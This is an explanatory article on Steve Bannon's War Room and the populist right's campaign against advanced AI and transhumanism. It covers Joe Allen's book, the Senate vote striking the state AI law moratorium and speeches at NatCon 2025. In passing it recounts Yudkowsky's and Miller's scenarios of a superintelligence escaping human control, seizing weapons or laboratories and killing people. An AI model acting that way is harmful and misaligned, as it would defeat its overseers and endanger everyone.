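# Steve Bannon's War Room and the populist campaign against advanced AI

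## The programme, Joe Allen and the case against transhumanism, 2023 to 2024

War Room is a daily American political programme that Steve Bannon has hosted since October 2019 as a video broadcast and podcast. Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House until August 2017, and had earlier run Breitbart News, a right-wing website. His audience is the populist wing of Trump's movement, and he has regularly covered artificial intelligence since 2023. At first, Bannon and his contributor Joe Allen warned on religious and cultural grounds that technologists wanted to merge human beings with machines. Jobs and the power of technology companies later became the main concerns. By May 2026 Bannon was one of more than 60 Trump allies asking the president to vet AI models before their release, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

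### Audience and accuracy

Bannon records in a basement studio near the US Capitol, for four hours each weekday and two on Saturdays, and the conservative channel Real America's Voice carries the video. Spotify removed the programme in November 2020, after Bannon talked on air of putting the heads of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease official, and FBI director Christopher Wray on pikes. YouTube deleted the War Room account on 8 January 2021, after Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani used an episode to blame Democrats for the attack on the Capitol two days earlier.

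War Room kept its audience after both bans. An AFP report of July 2023, which ABS-CBN News ran as *US podcast misinformation goes largely unchecked*, put the show's total downloads at more than 135 million. That figure covers several years, so it doesn't show the size of the daily audience. Figures for individual podcasts are mostly unavailable, so *Audible reckoning* (2023), a study of political podcasts by the Washington think tank Brookings, had to use the hosts' social media followings as a stand-in.

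The Brookings study is also the best measure of the programme's accuracy. It covered 36,603 episodes from 79 series. Software compared the transcripts with claims that the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false, and searched for keywords about fraud in the 2020 election and about the coronavirus pandemic. At least two people then read each match to decide whether the speakers endorsed or refuted the claim. War Room had the highest share of episodes containing a false or unsubstantiated claim, at close to 20%, against about 5% across all the series. The Hill noted in *Bannon podcast top spreader of misinformation, researchers say* (2023) that more than 130 of Bannon's episodes promoted stories of election fraud.

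Some conservatives rejected fact-checks as a measure of truth. Hot Air, in *Next up for censorship* (2023), complained that truth had become whatever fact-checkers claimed, and pointed to official advice on masks and vaccines that had since changed. Brookings partly addressed this objection by correcting for an imbalance in its sample, in which fact-checked statements came from conservative figures almost four times as often as from liberal ones. After the correction, podcasters were still 11 times more likely to pass on a conservative's false claim, though the correction can't show whether the fact-checkers' verdicts were right.

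The bigger limit for AI is that the data end in January 2022 and the keyword lists covered only the election and the pandemic. The 20% figure is a good reason to check what Bannon's guests say about AI, but it is not an error rate for that subject.

### From Huxley to the War Room

Transhumanism is the aim of using science and technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, used it in a fairly mild sense, to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". From the 1980s, writers such as the philosopher Max More linked it to specific technologies, including brain implants, gene editing and AI. Two other ideas usually accompany it. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer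 predict or steer events. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known proponent, expects it in 2045.

Bannon was attacking transhumanism well before ChatGPT existed. In a run of broadcasts in February 2021 he called it "a religion of the technocratic elite", said its followers wanted eternal life, and promised to show how it connected to experiments in a Wuhan laboratory. His guest Andrew Torba, who runs the social network Gab, said Silicon Valley wanted to put chips in people's brains and wrists and turn them into "digital serfs". Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, objected in *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* (2021) that Bannon was treating speculation as settled fact. He had urged his audience to buy *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book about humanity's possible futures, but left out its caution about whether any of those futures would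 arrive. The objection looks sound, and Allen later came close to making it himself. In an April 2023 interview with Hearts of Oak, a British podcast, he said that anyone who reads Harari carefully finds him warning repeatedly that these technologies are a recipe for digital dictatorship.

Before joining the programme, Allen spent about 15 years as an arena rigger, hanging lights and speakers above concert stages, and took a master's degree at Boston University, where he studied cognitive science and human evolution as they bear on religion. The pandemic shut the arenas. Bannon then read an article by Allen in The Federalist, a conservative magazine, about people who hope to upload their minds to computers. A producer wrote to Allen, he went on the show, and Bannon offered him a job that same day. Allen dates this to early 2021. He became transhumanism editor and still held that title in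 February 2024, when Hearts of Oak recorded *The Week According to Joe Allen* (2024). He has since become a figure in Humans First, a conservative group campaigning for AI regulation.

On air, Allen explains what technologists are building and, above all, what they say they want it to achieve. He covers brain implants, gene editing, digital currencies and embryos that mix human and monkey cells. He and Bannon also criticised Elon Musk, whom Allen called a "Trojan Tesla", according to Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*. In a second Hearts of Oak interview, in September 2023, Allen described transhumanism as "bracketed from the rest of the show" and said that many people, even in the War Room crowd, found it abstract and far off.

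### The argument of *Dark Aeon*

Allen answered those listeners with a book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Skyhorse Publishing and War Room jointly published it on 29 August 2023 under the imprint War Room Books. Because Bannon employed Allen, helped to publish the book and wrote its foreword, it is fair to treat it as the programme's own case against transhumanism.

Allen's case starts from a very broad definition. In a passage quoted in *The Darkside of AI* (2025), a sympathetic video essay by Academy of Ideas, he writes that transhumanism "is the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and that for now the merger consists of billions of people using smartphones. Such a definition also covers chatbots, palm scanners at supermarket tills and mRNA vaccines. The vaccines fit it badly, because they give cells temporary instructions for making a protein and don't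 change a person's DNA.

In the September interview, Allen explained that he put phones on the same path as brain implants because both raise the question of whether the person or the machine has more control. He described a cyborg as an organism and a machine that act on each other. Phone users feel that they are in charge, he argued, because nobody orders them to buy a particular meal or plane ticket, but companies and governments record what they do and, over time, shape what they want. On this view, an implant would shorten a connection that already exists.

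Musk's company Neuralink and its rival Synchron develop implants that let paralysed people type or move a robotic arm by thought. Allen accepts the benefit to a patient who cannot otherwise speak to his family. But he worries about a slide "from healing to enhancement", because the heads of both companies have said they hope eventually to enhance healthy people too.

Allen also argues that once people need a technology to take part in society, they lose the option of refusing it. If every shop takes only digital money, someone who refuses to use it can't buy food. His best example is the trucker convoy, a form of protest that depends on drivers who can choose where to go. In a country of self-driving lorries, whoever runs the system could stop the convoy at will. Superintelligence would add to the pressure to adopt technology, since people might feel they had to link their brains to AI to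 keep up with it. Musk has given this as a purpose of Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that avoiding a conflict with AI would take "some version of a merge".

Allen calls transhumanism a spiritual movement in the literal sense. He argues that it turns people away from a Creator who stands above the world and towards a machine they have made themselves, and that it offers a story about where history is going and promises salvation through technology. He connects it to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that saw the material body as something to escape. The last of his book's three parts is about religion. He is a Christian but dislikes the label because he thinks he behaves too badly to deserve it. Some of his evidence comes from technologists, such as Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, who said in 2021, "The reality is … we're creating God."

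Allen's advice is modest compared with the alarm in his 400-page book. He told Hearts of Oak that he had no real way to tell people how to live. He recommended that people hold on to their deepest spiritual resources, teach children to get by without the machines, and obstinately say no, a skill he thought many had practised during the pandemic. He expected the change to reach a farm in Kansas far more slowly than Silicon Valley, which leaves people room to choose their own course. This programme relies on personal refusal and requires no action from Congress.

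### From some founders to a whole industry

Allen's argument is weakest where it infers the intentions of an industry from the hopes of certain technologists. He can show that several very powerful men have talked about merging with machines, living far longer or building something like a god, but not that those hopes explain why a software company sells a chatbot to a school, since it would have ordinary commercial reasons to do so anyway.

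Allen concedes much of this. In April 2023 he said that, of the best-known technology billionaires, only the investor Peter Thiel had been an open transhumanist, and that even Thiel now regarded the movement as a fad that had passed. He told The Federalist's radio programme that year that it is "not like transhumanism is any one thing", and that the futurists he studies contradict one another. In the book he describes himself as "more agnostic than true believer" about whether the grander dreams will come true.

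Allen says that men like Musk hold all the values of transhumanism but avoid the word, which he calls a common ploy. This claim is nearly impossible to refute, because he can count both a founder who talks about merging with machines and one who never mentions the subject as confirmation. His second argument, that ambition and competition are enough to drive the work, is much stronger. "It's not a conspiracy," he said in September 2023, or at least not as far as he could tell, because too many rival parties are involved. If the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, were abolished, he argued, the same work would go on in Silicon Valley, and if Silicon Valley were abolished too, it would go on in Shenzhen. But this argument does not depend on transhumanism, since it would apply equally to a company whose staff had never heard of transhumanism.

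Transhumanists reply that people would be free to choose. Max More and others defend "morphological freedom", the right of adults to alter their own bodies as they see fit, and a right to alter oneself implies a right to decline. Humanity+, an organisation that promotes transhumanism, hosted an online debate between Allen and several of its experts, though in its notice, headed *Philosophy*, it described him as Bannon's "attack dog" and asked why such critics dwell on gods instead of "a more humane humanity". Allen answers that a right to decline means little once jobs, money and schooling all depend on the technology. The dispute is then about whether people who refuse could still live decently, which is more a question of law and economics than of religion.

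### GPT-4, the pause letter and the accelerationists

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".

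Allen gave his view of both on Hearts of Oak on 12 April. He cited the model's scores in the 99th percentile on a graduate admissions test and a biology olympiad, and thought it a large step towards general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across many fields as people do. He also explained, accurately enough, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear that a superintelligence indifferent to human life could seize weapons or laboratories and kill everyone. He said people should listen to such warnings, as they had needed to listen to warnings about the atom bomb. But he thought extinction distracted from the nearer dangers of surveillance, indoctrination and social control. He said a child who grew up with an AI tutor would trust it for life, a prospect he called "the most powerful brainwashing technology ever created". He mentioned in passing that copywriters, editors and lawyers were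 about to lose their work. He was also suspicious of the people giving these warnings, and described Musk and Yudkowsky as transhumanists themselves.

In the same interview, he said War Room's coverage of ChatGPT had concentrated on conservatives who liked the chatbot, including the psychologist Jordan Peterson and an Epoch Times commentator who saw it as a way to break the left. Allen thought the right was fooling itself if it expected to use such tools to win and then stop when it chose.

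The programme was not consistent about Musk. Within about a month, Allen called him a transhumanist in all but name and the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones welcomed him as an ally. Jones was Bannon's co-host on 16 May 2023, and Media Matters posted a clip as *Alex Jones says Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team"* (2023). In it, Jones credited Musk with a warning about people who "worship AI Gods", and listed Harari, Kurzweil and Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, among those to beware of. Bannon told Jones that new evidence was bearing out his theories every day.

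Meanwhile, a movement of accelerationists was forming in Silicon Valley who wanted AI developed as fast as possible, with few legal limits, rather than paused. They argue, according to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), that faster technological progress is the best remedy for most cultural problems, so governments should deregulate AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made himself the movement's spokesman in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Other sympathisers included Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the science investor Jim O'Neill, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

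Some accelerationists went further than the transhumanists Allen had written about. A comment under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a manifesto of the movement which professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". On this view, it would not much matter if future minds ran on silicon and human bodies were gone. Allen had distinguished a gentle transhumanism, which remakes people, from a harsh kind that welcomes their replacement, and the manifesto fits the harsh kind. People could want lighter regulation, and oppose an AI licensing law for example, without wanting humans replaced. But accelerationism was gaining supporters on the new right, among people whom Bannon might have counted as allies.

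Bannon spent four months of 2024, from 1 July, in a federal prison in Danbury, Connecticut, for contempt of Congress. Guest hosts kept the programme on the air. It is unclear how much of their time went to AI, as they also had the November election to cover. Bannon was released a week before the vote and was broadcasting within hours. After Trump won, Bannon turned his attention to Musk's closeness to the president-elect, and to ideas of Musk's that he called "techno-feudalist".

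## From transhumanism to jobs and the power of technology companies, January to August 2025

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 with Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seated behind him. Until then War Room had attacked such men chiefly for their beliefs about the human body and soul. Now the president Bannon supported was listening to them, and Bannon began to attack them as rivals for power, calling them oligarchs or "broligarchs". Reporters called the founders and investors allied with Trump the "tech right". Most of them wanted light regulation of AI.

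### The quarrel with Musk

In *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, Inskeep (2025) interviewed Bannon for National Public Radio on 17 January, three days before the inauguration. Bannon said that Zuckerberg, Bezos and others had "surrendered" after Trump won, and that Musk had sided with Trump earlier because he could see where the polls were heading. He also said they "don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance", an outlook he called "techno-feudalism". Bannon and Musk had already clashed over the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Musk had promised to "go to war" to keep it, Bannon wanted those jobs to go to Americans, and Trump took Musk's side.

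AI did not come up. Bannon even praised Musk for backing Trump in 2024, for bringing money and a social network to European politics, and for a cost-cutting drive that might "take down some of the regulatory apparatus". He was somewhat inconsistent, saying both that Musk had very little power and that the dispute with him was "a fundamental chasm". But he was already making two arguments that he later used against the AI companies, that Americans were losing skilled jobs and that a few very rich men had no commitment to democracy.

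War Room was attacking Musk long before this quarrel. Allen called him a "Trojan Tesla" in broadcasts that almost certainly aired in early 2022. Salvo's account of them is undated, but it mentions a recent Salvo article by Allen about a book by Klaus Schwab, *The sequel to his Great Reset is the Great Swindle*. Allen wrote there that Schwab's previous book, which came out in July 2020, had appeared a year and a half earlier. Salvo objected to Musk's plans for an automated workforce, but only as one part of a bad vision of the human future that also included brain chips, a godlike AI and an escape to Mars.

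War Room was attacking Musk's ideas about machines some three years before he competed with Bannon for Trump's attention, so their rivalry can explain the new emphasis on money and power better than the hostility itself. Salon suggested in June 2025 that AI might be just another front in the two men's struggle for influence. By then, Bannon was urging Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The struggle was real. According to Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 article for the technology site The Verge, populists inside the White House set Musk's departure in motion by convincing Trump that Musk's people were disloyal.

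### Bannon's case against the AI companies

Bannon gave the fullest version of his argument in early 2025 to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, when he spoke at a conference it co-hosted. The argument has several parts, and a reader can accept some without accepting them all.

Bannon's argument began with the singularity. "You have a convergence to a singularity, and it's not just artificial intelligence," he said, listing robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chips as technologies speeding towards the same point. He thought people would then have to choose whether to become "enhanced" human beings. AI safety researchers share some of this concern. Many expect AI to speed up its own development and fear that people could lose control of the result, but few think gene editing or brain chips have much to do with the danger.

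Bannon also objected to how few people are in charge of AI. "I'm against a completely unregulated AI driven by four people," he told Nguyen in July. He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Musk, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who unlike the others ran no AI laboratory. He later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Many safety researchers share this worry, and the 2023 pause letter said that society must not leave such decisions to unelected technology leaders. But Bannon had his own account of the men's motives. In a War Room broadcast that Salon quoted in June, he said they were acting for "their own efforts for eternal life", as well as for money and power.

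He told the Salient that Google, Facebook and Amazon had no competitors because the Justice Department had backed off and let them become monopolies. That was at least partly wrong, because the department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

Bannon's anger about money goes back to the financial crisis of 2008. In his telling, the government let Goldman Sachs, where he had once worked, borrow cheaply from the Federal Reserve, while the falling market frightened his father into selling telephone shares he had held for decades. Bannon thought the AI companies wanted the same kind of rescue and expected people on $35,000 a year to underwrite it. "Everybody's looking for the little guy to bail him out," he said. He put the companies' request at $500 billion and later in the same interview at $500 million. He may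 have meant Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House that January, but its backers had promised private money. Safety researchers also say that the public carries the risk, but they usually mean the risk of a catastrophe rather than a financial loss.

The companies answer most of these criticisms by pointing to competition with China. Bannon summarised their argument accurately enough, which is that the Chinese Communist Party is ahead, so American companies must grow, escape antitrust action and get government help. As a China hawk, he could not easily dismiss this argument, and he more or less admitted it when he said, "We've been put in a horrible situation." One possible response would be to deny China American chips, which some AI safety groups support, but he did not propose it in this interview.

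### The evidence on jobs

Bannon's most testable claim was about office work rather than factory work. He told the Salient that "the administrative and tech jobs at the entry-level", the kind that people hold in their twenties, would "be gone very shortly". Some executives agreed. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, a remark that Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cited in July 2025. The pause letter had also warned about job losses, though many safety researchers were much more concerned about losing control of AI.

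Bannon's own economic programme is poorly suited to the forecast because it is mostly about factories. More factory work would not do much for a young accountant whose job had gone to software. In a second interview, published in April, Bannon told Inskeep (2025) that high-value manufacturing had to return so that one wage could support a family.

Bannon also took the technologists' predictions at face value. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings work as marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money. If he is right, Bannon was publicizing the men he wanted to stop. Models improved so quickly over the following year that the warnings now look less like marketing, though the companies still have a financial incentive to make them.

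Later layoff figures partly supported Bannon, but they were much lower than he had led people to expect. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

The layoff count is a poor test of the entry-level claim. It relies on companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. It also misses jobs that employers never advertised, which is probably how AI would hurt most people looking for a first job. Bannon may still be right about the young, but layoffs on this scale fall far short of a whole class of jobs disappearing "very shortly".

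### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawyers call this kind of federal block on state laws preemption. Critics on the right called it "AI amnesty". The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the clause by then covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI and automated decision systems in interstate commerce, except laws that impose criminal penalties. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that a ban would have blocked, including rules on deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

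Senate rules require the provisions of a budget bill to concern money, so Senate Republicans tied the ban to broadband grants. A state that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new funds. A state that accepted any of that money also risked losing its whole share of a $42.5 billion programme, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained.

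The ban's supporters had a better case than War Room's guests acknowledged. Companies sell the same AI model in every state, so each state's rules could force changes to it, and the strictest large state could in effect decide for everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium in 2024, and its backers said it would give Congress time to write one national law. Accelerationists see every month that engineers spend complying with state rules as a month lost to China. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump, wanted "one set of rules, not 50", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the ban would let companies build technology for the armed forces without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". Supporters also had a constitutional argument,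 since Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce.

The clause's main weakness was that it would have suspended state rules before any federal rule existed to replace them, and Congress had a poor record of writing one. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made this point about protections for children and for copyright. "But you know who has passed it?" she asked. "The states."

Opposition was broad well before War Room focused on the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with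 16 other governors. The Heritage Foundation and child-safety groups also objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Even Amodei, one of Bannon's four men, wrote against it in The New York Times. Republican dissenters in the Senate cited jobs as well as deepfakes and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

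By Sunday 29 June the opponents seemed to have lost. Blackburn, until then the most outspoken Republican critic, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on a five-year ban on state AI laws that would exempt those on child safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.

### War Room on 30 June

At 8am on Monday, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump who runs the Article III Project, an advocacy group, called Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of War Room. He thought the compromise was worse than the original. On air he urged viewers to call their senators and reject an amnesty for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He and Bannon continued the appeal for hours with other guests. Davis later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 times per senator.

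After Davis went off the air, Bannon rang Blackburn and promised her the audience's support if she abandoned the deal. At about 6pm he announced on the programme that she had done so. She confirmed it two hours later, then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in filing an amendment to delete the clause. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, also signed on. Meanwhile, Davis texted Trump and called his staff to ask that the president stay neutral, and Trump made no statement. At around 4.30am on 1 July the Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recorded. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban.

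The revolt was smaller than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors were enough to pass the amendment, and Cruz himself voted for it once he saw that he had lost. Accounts conflict on why Blackburn changed her mind, which matters more than the margin. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, said events had "basically" gone as the two men described them. But Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

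Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, offered a different explanation. Late on Sunday the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the compromise might not protect the child-safety laws Blackburn cared about, and on Monday several advocacy groups pressed Senate leaders about the analysis. This explanation fits Blackburn's statement that evening, in which she complained that the clause could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

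Most likely, both accounts are partly true. Governors and child-safety groups had already made the ban hard for Republicans to defend, and LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal. War Room made leaving much safer, because she could expect Trump's most committed voters to approve. Davis's private appeal to Trump may have mattered as much as the broadcast, since Trump could probably have kept Republican senators united by speaking up. However, only Davis's own account connects that appeal to Trump's silence.

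Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI". The newsletter Transformer described it as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and guessed that the ban would have passed if it had covered only state laws aimed at extreme risks. The coalition also had no shared programme. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. Cruz and his House allies planned to try again, and Trump took up preemption in an executive order that December.

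### Religion beside economics

In August 2025, within two months of the vote, Allen stood in for Bannon as host and interviewed Grayson Quay, a conservative journalist and the author of *The Transhumanist Temptation*. The subject would have suited the programme equally well in 2023. Allen had not softened his view. Later that year he told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake, and that even a dogged atheist should find it disturbing.

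Bannon appears to take the religious charge at least as seriously as Allen does. In his June broadcast, Bannon called the heads of the AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", which Allen told Salon was a figure of speech. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it more literally than Allen himself would. Many believers were milder than either man. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May said they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not slow down.

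The proposed remedy had changed since 2023, when Allen recommended personal refusal. Bannon told The Harvard Salient that refusal would not be enough. He guessed that at least a third of the population would accept a chip if it helped their golf or got their children into Harvard. Catholic, Muslim and Jewish parents who objected would then see their own children lose opportunities, and many would give in. So although he still thought culture comes before politics, he said that in this case "you're going to need some regulatory apparatus".

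## The National Conservatism Conference of September 2025

Officials and congressional staff would have to design the regulatory apparatus that Bannon now wanted, and many of them attend the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon. Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American political theorist, started this gathering of the nationalist right in 2019. It had met in London, Rome, Orlando and Brussels, according to the Washington Examiner's *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement* (2025), before NatCon 5 opened at a Washington hotel on 2 September 2025. About 1,200 people registered, including many who worked in the Trump administration. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Russell Vought, the budget director, spoke. Vice President JD Vance owed part of his rise to speeches at earlier NatCons.

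### Technology at earlier conferences

In 2022, more than 70 national conservatives signed a statement of principles saying that the free market "cannot be absolute", according to Mohammadi (2026) in *NatCon's pro-Israel conference hides a deeper split on the Right*. Their complaints about technology companies have since changed. At earlier NatCons, they discussed technology and AI in terms of censorship, economic concentration and American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

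A panel at NatCon 4, in July 2024, illustrates the older approach. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation said that conservatives needed "our own affirmative vision for AI". She argued that if Americans built AI with American values and offered it to the world, it would hold back Chinese language models with socialist values built in. She also proposed a digital bill of rights to protect families' freedom to use computing power as they saw fit. Mike Benz, a former State Department official, blamed NATO for online censorship, and a Polish sociologist described how social media damages the mind. The Daily Signal reported that Frederick also drew an optimistic lesson from religion. She said that because people bear the image of God, they can and should bend the machines to their will.

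Fourteen months later the mood was much darker. Nguyen reported in The Verge article *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels at NatCon 5 dealt explicitly with technology. Brad Littlejohn of the think tank American Compass counted only two breakout sessions devoted to AI in *The right's looming war over AI*, his column for the Christian magazine WORLD. The two counts are compatible because Nguyen's included schools, defence and social media.

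Rachel Bovard gave the opening speech. She is a vice president of the Conservative Partnership Institute, which supports conservative staff in Washington, and sits on the board of the foundation that runs NatCon. She said that conservatism is about "human dignity and human flourishing", so nobody can be both a transhumanist and a conservative. She advised any young men on the tech right who were drawn to gene-edited, laboratory-grown babies to throw away their phones and "talk to more girls".

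### Miller's talk and Sankar's reply

That same day, the panel "AI and the American Soul" included psychology professor Geoffrey Miller of the University of New Mexico, Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, and the writers Spencer Klavan and Jeffrey Tucker. Miller gave the most radical speech on AI at the conference. He called superintelligence a false god that would ruin five things national conservatives care about, namely survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

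Miller put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50%. But he had found that many people were oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, and artificial companions would make real husbands and wives seem dull. He compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would take American jobs, never assimilate, and multiply from a few to billions.

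Miller's argument about work was more careful. Economists usually say that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. He answered that artificial general intelligence, by definition, can do any task a capable person can, so it would take the new jobs too, and learn them faster than anyone could retrain. Families would then live on welfare payments funded by taxes on the AI companies, and he doubted that the companies would keep paying for generations.

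He also replied to the argument about China. If neither the United States nor China can control a superintelligence, he said, the race to build one will end in disaster for both, and both gain by stopping. He wanted a worldwide ban, enforced through treaties, and a campaign to shame anyone who tried to build such a system. The reasoning holds only if both governments believe that control is impossible. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to build one in secret, so the ban would depend largely on evidence that could persuade both Beijing and Washington.

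Miller had less support for his claim that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is to cause extinction. Many engineers who build the systems know them very well and don't expect a catastrophe. People who are already worried are also more likely to study the risks, so specialists in those risks would be more worried than other people even if studying them changed nobody's mind.

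Later that afternoon, Miller took the microphone at a panel on heroism and confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces and other government agencies. Sankar had just argued that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. He said its people were globalist, secular transhumanists who "explicitly want mass unemployment" and see humanity as a mere starter program for superintelligence. Heads of AI companies have predicted mass unemployment, which is different from wanting it.

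Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's broadly secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in artificial general intelligence, but he thought people could reject that belief and keep the technology. He said nobody can undo the invention of AI, but that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future". He saw AI as a tool and thought the people who would benefit were enterprising Americans who worked hard to use it. He also called AI "a uniquely American phenomenon" that could spread the country's values, which is similar to what Frederick had argued in 2024.

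Sankar is also critical of American business. In March 2026 he asked why companies had lost interest in freedom after the Cold War and cared only about prosperity, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026). He wanted the country to rebuild its defence industry, thought it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon, and said AI should make American workers more prosperous. A populist could accept nearly all of this. Sankar's remedy for companies without loyalty to the country is to recruit them into its defence, which would also be good for Palantir's business.

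The two men were partly arguing about different things. Sankar was defending software that people direct, while Miller mainly objected to future systems that nobody could direct. Much of what Sankar said about such software may be true, but calling AI a tool does not answer Miller's objection. Sankar's phrase "uniquely American" also goes too far, because the race with China makes sense only if China has strong AI of its own.

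### Hawley and the working man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke on the last day, 4 September. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in the Mesopotamian epic who searches for a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. Hawley accused the "tech barons" of the same search. He argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, whereas transhumanism treats ordinary human limits as defects to remove. In his view, farmers and construction workers have no place in a future where everyone lives in the cloud, because they make their living through physical work. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

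Part of Hawley's evidence was a 1957 essay by Julian Huxley. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley took this to mean that only an elite would rise. That reading is unfair, since Huxley also wrote that humanity could transcend itself "in its entirety". But Hawley was right that Huxley was a eugenicist. Hawley's worry about inequality also doesn't depend on Huxley, because rich people would probably be the first to afford any treatment that greatly extended life.

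Most of the speech's practical content concerned work. Hawley cited a chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once. His office headlined the threat to "the Working Man" when it publicised the speech in *ICYMI* (2025). He made four proposals:

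- Reserve most jobs for people. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment.
- Give Americans property rights in their data, let them sue companies that use it, and repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.
- Make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, have the government inspect all the most advanced AI systems, and set strict standards for chatbots that talk to children.
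- Leave the states free to pass their own AI laws while Congress decides what to do.

The inspection proposal went further than Bannon's general talk of regulation, and Hawley made it eight months before Bannon and other Trump allies asked the president to vet new models. Hawley was less hostile to the technology than Miller. He called the transhumanist future "only one possible future" and wanted AI to make workers more productive. He was close to Sankar on that point, but thought it would require laws. In WORLD, Littlejohn approved of Hawley's distinction, arguing that a conservative can condemn an ideology or a business model without condemning a technology that people can still steer.

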